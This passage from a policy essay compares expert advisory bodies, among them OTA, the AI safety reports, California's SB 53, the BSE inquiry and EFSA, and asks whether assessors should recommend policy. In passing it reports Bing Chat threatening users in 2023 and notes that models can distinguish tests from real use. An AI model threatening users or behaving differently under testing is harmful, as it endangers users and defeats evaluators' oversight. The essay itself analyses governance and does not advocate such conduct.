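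**OTA had too few defenders.** It worked mainly for committee chairs, and when about a third of the members changed in 1995, many of the new ones had never heard of it. Bimber concludes in *The Death of an Agency* (1998) that Congress targeted OTA because it had a tiny budget, low visibility and no constituency. According to Graves, 48 House Republicans backed a proposal to save it by cutting its budget by about a third and moving its work to the Congressional Research Service, but party leaders defeated the proposal.

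The last explanation seems the strongest, because it explains why Republicans chose OTA over other agencies that were also slow or that conservatives also disliked. They needed something to abolish, and few members would miss OTA.

### Whether neutrality protected it

Cato Unbound suggests that OTA lacked defenders because it was neutral. It never took sides, so it made few enemies but also gave nobody a strong reason to fight for it. A less neutral OTA might have survived with the support of one party.

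A comparison with the other agencies that served Congress makes this less convincing.

| Agency | Did it recommend policies? | Who relied on it | What happened in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | No, after its first assessment | Mainly committee chairs | Congress closed it |
| Congressional Budget Office | No | Members who needed the cost of a bill | It survived |
| Congressional Research Service | No | Any member with a question | It survived |
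| GAO | Yes | Committees and members overseeing federal agencies | It survived, but lost 39% of its staff between 1992 and 1998 |

Two agencies that made no recommendations survived, so neutrality alone can't have caused OTA's closure. GAO did make recommendations and was still cut deeply. Members of Congress needed the two surviving agencies' work all the time, but could go through a whole term without needing anything from OTA. The Congressional Research Service, for example, was answering about half a million questions a year by the early 2000s.

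Taking sides would also have been risky. The Democrats were the obvious party for OTA to side with because they had controlled Congress for most of its existence, but they had just lost their majority. An openly Democratic OTA would probably have closed just as quickly, with fewer Republicans trying to save it.

Neutrality probably helped OTA recover its reputation after 1979, but OTA also needed to be useful to enough people. The UN panel on AI may face a similar problem. Diplomats in New York and Geneva know its work, but finance or industry ministers who have never used its findings will have little reason to defend the panel when the General Assembly reviews it.

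OTA has also been hard to bring back, even though Congress never repealed the law that created it. In 2018 the House voted 217 to 195 against giving it $2.5 million, with only 15 Republicans in favour. The House approved $6 million the next year, but the final budget didn't include the money. The office still had no funding in late 2025, according to Capitol Hill Citizen.

### Whether recommending costs experts trust

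OTA is a single case, and nobody can know how its history would have differed if it had made recommendations. But experiments can at least test whether people trust experts less after the experts take a position.

Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, randomly assigned 1,235 American adults to see one of six versions of a statement by a fictional climate scientist. The versions ranged from a plain report of a finding to support for a specific policy.

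The scientist's credibility was about equally high in five of the six versions, including one where he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. None of the versions significantly changed trust in climate scientists as a group.

This is evidence against the view that any recommendation destroys trust. The two specific policies had different effects, so the content of a recommendation seems to matter as well as the fact of making one. But only about 200 people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of credibility.

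An experiment on party politics found the largest losses of trust. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) surveyed 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021 and told a random selection of them about the endorsement. Donald Trump's supporters who were told trusted *Nature* much less than those who were not. They also requested far fewer *Nature* articles when offered information about vaccines, so the endorsement affected their behavior as well as their survey answers. Their trust in scientists in general was lower too.

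Biden's supporters trusted *Nature* slightly more, but most of these gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The endorsement lost *Nature* some readers' trust, and Zhang found little sign that it changed anyone's view of either candidate.

Surveys address the different question of what people want scientists to do. Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2021) found that most of the German and American public, and most climate scientists, supported policy advocacy by climate researchers. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people, and about 52% thought scientists should be more involved in making policy.

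Americans are more divided. For *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking*, the Pew Research Center (2024) surveyed 9,593 adults and found that 51% wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates, while 48% wanted them to concentrate on establishing the facts. Among Democrats, 67% wanted scientists to take an active part, compared with only 35% of Republicans.

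People who like advocacy in general may still resent advice they disagree with, so these surveys can't show that recommending is safe. The party gap probably matters more to an official body than the average. OTA needed support from both parties on its board. If it had gained a little trust among Democrats and lost a lot among Republicans, the average change in public trust might have looked tolerable while its position in Congress became much weaker. The UN panel has the same problem with rival governments.

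These studies apply only loosely to official bodies, because they mostly concern how members of the public, rather than ministers, respond to individual scientists or a journal. A policy recommendation from a committee is also much milder than endorsing a candidate. But the fictional climate scientist had never promised to stay out of policy, whereas a panel whose mandate forbids recommendations would break a rule by making one. A government that disliked the advice could then object to the breach without discussing the evidence. None of the experiments tested this situation.

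### How governments have used the AI reports

Readers of the AI reports have often added recommendations that the reports did not make. Some news coverage of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said it "recommends solutions", although Bengio and colleagues had put policy recommendations outside its scope. A panel's most prominent supporters can have a similar effect, which the panel cannot control. At the launch of the UN panel's report, António Guterres said "do not wait", so governments heard the findings and his advice at the same event.

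The UN panel was due to present its findings in July 2026 at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gave governments little formal opportunity to act on them. Under the General Assembly's rules, the co-chairs summarize the two-day meeting, and governments don't have to negotiate a decision there. Talks on common priorities come later, before a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. A minister could therefore praise the panel's report in Geneva without accepting any particular finding or promising to act on it.

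The *International AI Safety Report* has been available to officials for longer. Its first edition came out in January 2025, shortly before an AI summit in Paris that it was meant to inform. The UK had commissioned the report but, like the United States, declined to sign the summit's declaration. The declaration was a political text, and the British government objected to it for reasons other than the science. Still, the refusal shows that commissioning an assessment commits a government to little.

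Other documents have used the report more directly. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI researchers, explicitly builds on it. The report could plausibly have influenced these priorities, because a survey of open questions is a natural starting point for deciding what to study. But many of the researchers had been working on these problems for years, and some would have proposed similar priorities without it.

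The first edition is also indirectly connected to California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. An expert report on frontier AI policy, requested by the state's governor, cites the first edition, and SB 53's opening findings refer to the group that wrote that report.

The citations show that the evidence was available to people who advised the legislature, but not that the international report helped to produce the law. The Californian group made recommendations of its own, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks. Legislators could have taken the idea from either, or from earlier bills. The second edition of the international report can't have influenced SB 53, since it came out about four months later.

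The link between OTA's polygraph report and the 1988 law is stronger, because OTA had examined the same use of polygraphs that Congress then restricted. An equivalent for AI would be a testing rule that a government rewrote after reading in a report that models can distinguish tests from real use. The change between drafts would be better evidence of influence than footnotes citing the report, especially if officials recorded the finding as their reason.

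The two AI bodies could look for such cases by asking governments which findings they had used, in which decisions, and what they would otherwise have done. Officials might exaggerate because following the science makes them look good, so researchers would need to check the answers against drafts and minutes. They should also ask about proposals that governments dropped. If a ministry concluded from a finding that a planned rule wouldn't work, the report would have been useful even though no law cited it.

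## When expert bodies recommend instead

Several expert bodies, including some that advise on AI, make recommendations, and they have good reasons to. A recommendation is easier to trace through a government than a finding, because it specifies an action and anyone can check whether the government took it.

### The case for giving an answer

Ministers and officials have little time to study a long consequence table, and a small country may have only two or three officials working on AI. If experts who have spent a year on the evidence won't say which option they would choose, the officials will probably ask someone who knows less or has something to sell.

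Making no recommendation also tends to favour the status quo. A law stays as it is until somebody changes it, so people who want no change need only prolong the discussion, which is easier when there are nine options and no recommendation. This doesn't always mean less regulation. If a testing rule is already due to start next year, the lack of a recommendation makes it more likely to go ahead.

Some options are also better than others on almost any values. Suppose companies that sell synthetic DNA could check their customers cheaply. Someone who expects AI to help amateurs make viruses would want the checks, and someone who thinks AI adds nothing might want them too, because they would also hinder an attacker who learned everything from a textbook. If experts describe these checks and a plainly worse option in the same neutral tone, they make the choice look more open than it is. They can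 avoid this without making a recommendation by writing that the checks do at least as well as the alternative on every effect the experts examined.

The evidence dilemma provides another argument. Waiting for stronger evidence is a choice, and people may be harmed in the meantime. An expert body that writes only that "the evidence is not yet sufficient" comes close to advising governments to wait. It also treats every action as needing the same amount of evidence, although a government needs much less evidence to ask companies for their test results than to ban a model.

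An assessment body could answer part of this argument by treating "wait a year" as an option and estimating the downsides of waiting and what anyone would learn. Many AI researchers want to go further and tell governments which rules to adopt before the evidence improves, though they disagree about which rules.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. While Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign it, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), a statement on how governments should use evidence. They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. They warned that major laws passed without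 a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. Newsom vetoed the bill five days after the statement was published.

Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to act, and asked for more research on AI risks, more openness from developers, an early warning system and better defences. They also proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible developments, such as a model gaining a specific dangerous capability, to candidate policy responses. But many readers were suspicious of the timing. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* noted that many people calling for evidence-based policy were critics of SB 1047 who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

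Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence can stop governments from ever getting the evidence. They gave several reasons why the existing research is a poor guide to what is dangerous:

- Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.
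- Some harms are harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults a demographic group, but subtler prejudice in the associations it makes is easier to miss.
- A good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings.
- Companies that regulation would affect carry out or pay for much of the research.

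Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice telling firms to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. If nobody records a danger, a government that waits for evidence of it may never get it.

Casper and colleagues conclude that weak evidence supports different decisions about two kinds of rule. "Substantive" regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and "process" regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, whereas a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. The researchers accept that a limited understanding of AI can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce information.

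The threshold formula from the example of delaying a model, *p* > F / (F + M), shows why this distinction matters. Suppose a government can start a rule now or wait a year until it knows whether a danger is real. Here F is the loss from having the rule for that year if the danger is not real, and M is the extra loss from not having it if the danger is real. The figures in this example are invented.

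| Rule | F | M | Start now if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers need a licence to release a model | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Developers must report their test results | 0.2 | 1 | 17% |

A government that puts the probability at 30% should start the reporting rule now and hold off on the licence. The reports may also change that estimate, which the formula doesn't account for. If outsiders can't learn whether the danger is real without those reports, waiting a year before requiring them won't provide the answer.

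The same formula supports the other side if rules are hard to repeal. Suppose a government would need five years to repeal the reporting rule if it had introduced it by mistake. F would then be 1.0 instead of 0.2, and the threshold would rise to 50%. Casper and colleagues answer the related worry that reporting rules would lead to stricter ones later. They say this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

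Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process regulation, including registering the most capable models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine. Canada, the UK and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute for studying AI. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which seems fair for a form that takes a day to complete. That description is less convincing for the whole list, because one goal would do much more than produce information. It would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, so a company could lose a lawsuit for being less careful than its rivals, though that may be desirable.

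Casper and colleagues also raised a conflict of interest. They found that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 statement had ties to for-profit companies that the statement didn't list. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. The signatories later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they still didn't name the companies. The conflict of interest doesn't show that their argument was wrong, but it matters more for a recommendation than for a finding, because readers can check a finding against the data, while a recommendation also depends on how the people making it weighed the costs to companies.

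The comparison with older industries also needs some care. Casper and colleagues print three calls for more evidence side by side and invite readers to guess which came from the debates over tobacco, climate change and AI. The three sound alike, but tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* points out that some leaders of AI companies emphasise the risks of theirs. *Smokescreen* considers one cynical explanation, that these leaders want regulators to depend on them for guidance. If so, a government would need independent evidence just as much, but would have to watch for exaggeration as well as denial.

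In July 2025 all 17 signatories, joined by three other researchers, published a longer proposal. This time they listed many of their company ties. They acknowledged that people had sometimes used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and they cited Casper and colleagues on the harm such calls can do. They mainly advised governments to adopt policies that speed up the production of evidence.

| Question | Bommasani and colleagues, September 2024 | Casper and colleagues, February 2025 | The 17 signatories and three others, July 2025 |
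|---|---|---|---|
| What should governments do when evidence is weak? | Invest in research and avoid highly committal policy | Pass process rules now, and perhaps postpone substantive ones | Use policy to produce evidence faster |
| Should developers have to disclose more? | Requirements would help, but their details need study | Yes, including security measures and computing power | Yes, to governments and especially to the public |
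| Who should test models? | Developers and researchers, before and after release | Developers and independent assessors, as a legal duty | Developers and trusted outsiders, with incentives from government |
| Should rules depend on how much computing power a model used? | Existing cut-offs lack solid evidence | Yes, at least for process rules | Not as the only criterion |

By the summer of 2025, both groups wanted compulsory disclosure, outside testing and reports of harm after release, but they still differed over how much to require. The later proposal also still emphasized "marginal risk", the danger AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues point out that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative, so a government that insists on knowing it before acting may wait a long time.

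Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper both helped write the first *International AI Safety Report*. Researchers who disagreed about regulation could evidently work on a common account of the evidence, which supports the case for keeping assessment separate from policy recommendations. But when they turned to recommendations, they agreed about quite a lot, and a minister can't learn that from an assessment that leaves out all recommendations.

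### What governments did with the advice

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made seven recommendations, including an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments. A few days after the report came out, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create both. Diplomats had been negotiating the compact for months, so the advisory body's interim report and its members' conversations with governments probably mattered more than the final report.

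Governments were more cautious about money. The advisory body had recommended a global fund to help poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure, but the compact only asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways of paying for such work. The members had also considered an international AI agency and decided not to recommend one yet. The body therefore succeeded with proposals that cost little and were not binding. Oddly, its policy recommendations also helped to create a scientific panel that is not allowed to make any.

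Advice and law were more closely linked in California. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of academics to advise on how the state should deal with the most capable models. The group published its conclusions on 17 June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) and did not endorse a particular bill. According to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025), the group took a "trust but verify" approach and emphasised transparency, reporting of harmful events and thresholds that can change with the technology.

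Three weeks earlier, the state Senate had passed SB 53, which Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) describes as a whistleblower bill. By September the bill was much broader. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations".

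| Theme of the expert report | What SB 53 contained in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, but the bill sets no standard for the precautions themselves |
| Reports of harmful events | Developers tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
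| Thresholds that can change | A state department advises legislators each year on whether to redefine which models and developers the law covers |
| Trust but verify | Whistleblowers get legal protection and developers may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but no independent auditor checks them |

The changes to the bill suggest that the report had some influence, but the experts may have given the bill political cover more than ideas. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had already proposed stronger versions of several of the same measures in SB 1047. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, Wiener needed a reason for him to accept the measures, and the governor's own experts provided one.

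The analysis also lists the concessions that legislators made to opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The legislators, rather than the experts, clearly made the decision. Their bargaining left the law relying more on trust than on verification, and the public could compare the result with the expert report.

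The UK's Climate Change Committee has a stronger position than either group because the Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to respond to it. The committee recommends a "carbon budget", a limit on the country's emissions over five years. Ministers may choose a different limit but must publish their reasons. They must also respond to the committee's regular progress reports. Governments set each of the first six budgets at the recommended level. In May 2019 the committee recommended a target of net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made it law the next month.

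The committee has had less success with the policies needed to meet those limits, such as a new heating system in every house, which are harder for ministers to accept than a distant target. Its progress reports repeatedly criticise governments for falling behind.

This arrangement works partly because Parliament set the aim. The Climate Change Act sets a target for 2050 and requires the Climate Change Committee to consider effects on the economy, public spending, energy supplies and poorer households. The committee can recommend a carbon budget without deciding whether Britain should cut emissions. This keeps it out of that political dispute only while the parties share the aim, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act.

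No government has given an AI body an aim that specific. But the duty to reply can also apply to reports without recommendations. A parliament could require ministers to respond to a list of options by saying which they had chosen and how they had weighed the effects. This would answer much of the complaint that such reports are easy to ignore, without requiring the experts to choose an option.

### Mad cow disease and advice that had already weighed the costs

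In 1986 British government scientists identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease in cattle. Ministers asked a small group under the zoologist Richard Southwood whether BSE threatened people. The group reported in February 1989 that the risk was remote, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease from BSE. The new disease has killed almost 180 people in Britain.

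An inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000 on what had gone wrong. Much of its criticism concerned how the scientists had explained their advice and how officials had used it. It did not blame the scientists for failing to predict the future.

Southwood's group had recommended destroying cattle with visible symptoms and keeping the riskiest organs out of baby food. It didn't recommend keeping those organs out of other food when they came from cattle that seemed healthy but might be infected. The inquiry found that the group had considered which precautions were reasonably practicable but hadn't made that reasoning clear. A minister reading the advice couldn't tell why the group hadn't recommended a wider ban. Scientists might decide against one because they thought the danger was one in a million, or because they thought it was one in 20 but considered a ban impossible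 to enforce. A minister would want to know which, because a government can pay to improve enforcement.

For years, officials cited the group's conclusion as a scientific finding that beef was safe. Later in 1989, ministers banned the riskiest organs from all human food, going further than the scientists had asked, but the original advice had already made this necessary precaution look optional. The inquiry concluded that the government had played down how important the ban was for public health, and slaughterhouses often failed to follow it properly.

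The problem continued with the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), which advised the government on BSE from 1990. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003), a commentary on the inquiry, reports that two departments "virtually delegated" policymaking to the committee. Its chair, John Pattison, wrote a letter expressing a "high degree of confidence" that beef in the shops was safe to eat. This went beyond a finding about the disease, because whether food is safe enough to eat depends on how much risk people will accept. The letter also made the committee look like a supporter of the beef market.

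The arrangement suited ministers, who could say they were following the science, and scientists, who saw their advice become policy. But it left nobody clearly responsible for deciding how much risk the public should run. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2001), a speaker said that ministers and officials had tended to rely too much on scientific committees for policy advice, and that dissenting scientists had been derided. If a committee's advice is also the government's policy, a scientist who questions the evidence seems to be attacking the government.

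Phillips did not conclude that committees should supply only facts. Where a decision involves matters outside a committee's expertise, such as the effect on farmers, the inquiry thought it better to ask for the possible policies and the implications of each than for a single answer. It also wanted committees to explain their reasoning and any principle of risk management they had applied. For Southwood's group, this might have meant publishing two separate statements:

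> Infected cattle that show no symptoms may carry the disease in their brains and spinal cords. We think the risk to people is remote, but we have little evidence, and if we are wrong many people could die.

> We have not recommended a ban on eating these organs because we doubt that slaughterhouses could remove them reliably. Ministers may judge this differently.

The wording is invented, but a minister could have accepted the first statement and challenged the second. Publishing only the first would have left out useful knowledge about slaughterhouses.

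### Dividing assessment from decision

The two sides of this division are usually called risk assessment and risk management. Assessors estimate how likely and how serious a harm is, and managers decide what to do about it. The US National Research Council set out the distinction in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. The report divided assessment into four steps, which mostly correspond to the parts of the earlier formula for biological attacks that use AI.

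| Step | Question about a chemical | Question about an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can it cause cancer? | Can it help someone make a biological weapon? |
| Dose-response assessment | How much does the risk rise with the dose? | How much does a given amount of help raise the chance of success? |
| Exposure assessment | How many people take in how much of it? | How many people would try, and with what access to the model? |
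| Risk characterisation | How many extra cancers should people expect? | How much extra harm should people expect? |

The Red Book's committee wanted regulatory agencies to keep risk assessment and risk management distinct in their documents and their thinking. It rejected a proposal to move assessment out of the agencies, because assessors who never talk to regulators may answer questions that no regulator has. People often misremember the Red Book as a call to put assessors and managers in separate organisations.

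The committee also recognised that assessors can't avoid judgements that affect policy. For example, they have to decide whether a chemical that causes tumours in mice should count as dangerous to people when no human data exist. The committee asked agencies to write guidelines for such gaps in evidence in advance, so that assessors would not decide each case to get the result they wanted. AI testers could do the same by agreeing beforehand how to score a partly correct answer to a dangerous request.

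The European Union went further and put risk assessment and decision-making in separate organisations. After the BSE crisis and other food scares, it created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002. EFSA assesses risks, while the European Commission and member governments decide what to allow. In 2023, EFSA reviewed the weedkiller glyphosate and found no "critical areas of concern", though it listed several gaps in the data. Member governments did not reach the required majority for or against renewing glyphosate's approval, so the Commission renewed it for ten years.

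This made the political decision visible. Governments that had the same assessment voted differently, and each had to defend its vote. However, the phrase "critical areas of concern" is less neutral than it sounds. EFSA reserves it for problems serious enough to rule out every proposed use, so an assessment that finds none implies that the Commission may grant approval. EFSA did not choose that standard by itself, because EU law sets the conditions for approval.

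Britain considered similar limits after Phillips. Hansard (2000) records a question to the environment minister about whether the committee on releases of genetically modified organisms would in future assess risks, leave managing them to others and give no policy advice. Such a rule would stop another SEAC from making policy, but it might also stop scientists from warning that a precaution won't work. The Royal Society's *Scientific Advice and Policy Making* called the government's guidelines on scientific committees robust but raised a different concern, that departments would think of them only in a crisis, even though ministers need scientific advice for ordinary policy too.

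Experts can also make their recommendations conditional. Many medical panels use a system called GRADE to rate the evidence and the strength of a recommendation separately. A strong recommendation means that nearly all well-informed patients would want the treatment. A conditional one means that many would and many would not, so the doctor should find out what the patient cares about. This is a good answer to the argument that some options are better on almost any values, because a panel can strongly recommend those options without giving a single answer for the rest. GRADE also allows a strong recommendation on weak evidence in some cases, such as when a treatment might save someone who would otherwise die.

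The system only partly applies to AI. A patient mostly bears the results of her own choice, but an AI testing rule benefits some people and hurts others. An AI panel that called a rule "strongly recommended" would need to show that developers, users and people who never use AI would all want it, or admit that it was putting some groups' interests ahead of others'.

A recommendation can also be conditional on future evidence. The 2024 blueprint and the 2025 proposal both included this idea, which the 2025 proposal called "if-then" protocols. Experts who disagree about whether AI will soon help novices make viruses may still agree in advance on what to do if a trial shows that it does.

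The trial with 153 novices shows how precise such an agreement has to be. Suppose a government had promised to require filters on all models "if a trial shows that AI helps novices". Opponents of the filters would have pointed to the trial's main measure, and supporters to the more favourable analysis the researchers added later. The agreement would need to specify the measure, the cut-off and what happens if the trial is too small to settle the question. Setting the cut-off is a value judgement, so an expert body that set it alone would be making the central choice in advance and leaving ministers to carry it out.

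### Experts who assess and also campaign

Some experts divide the work between their own roles rather than between organisations. Yoshua Bengio cannot recommend policies as chair of the *International AI Safety Report* or co-chair of the UN panel, but he often does so as an individual. In 2024 he supported SB 1047 and was the lead author of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science* which argued that governments should be ready to license the most capable systems and halt their development if necessary. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

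Critics can reasonably object that he has an interest in what the assessments find, because a report concluding that the danger was small would weaken the case for policies he has spent years supporting. He has final responsibility for the *International AI Safety Report*, and small choices in it matter a lot, such as whether a summary first mentions that some experts find loss of control implausible or that others think it deserves attention. Even an honest person who is convinced of the danger may make these choices in ways that emphasize it without noticing.

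The IPCC has faced the same complaint. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a network of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC after errors in one of its reports. The reviewers noted criticism of IPCC leaders for public statements that seemed to support particular climate policies, and warned that straying into advocacy could only hurt the IPCC's credibility. They recommended guidelines on who may speak for the IPCC and how.

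Bengio's defenders can say that a rule against public opinions would exclude many of the most knowledgeable people, and that the rest would still have opinions. Readers who know what he thinks can look for its influence in the text, which they couldn't do if the chair kept his views private. So many experts and outside reviewers worked on the 2026 report that he could not easily have turned it into a campaign document. The experiments on trust also suggest that most kinds of advocacy do little harm to a scientist's credibility, though they did not test the chair of an official body. A scientist who believes that many people may die also has a duty as a citizen to say so.

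These are good reasons to let an assessment's leaders speak publicly, but weaker reasons to give a campaigner the last word on a disputed sentence, because readers can't see the alternatives that the Chair rejected. The UN panel spreads this power among 40 members, which helps, but its two co-chairs don't balance each other on policy. In September 2025, Maria Ressa announced at the UN a public call for international "red lines" on AI, and Bengio signed it.

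An assessment body could reduce the problem without silencing anyone. Leaders could publish a list of the policies and bills they have supported, next to their financial interests. They could avoid campaigning for a specific law in the weeks around a report's release, when journalists are most likely to confuse the campaign with the report. When a passage bears directly on a policy the Chair publicly supports, someone who opposes the policy could have the final say on the passage's wording, and the Chair could add a signed dissent. For a passage on outside testing, that person might be a researcher who thinks such tests give false reassurance.
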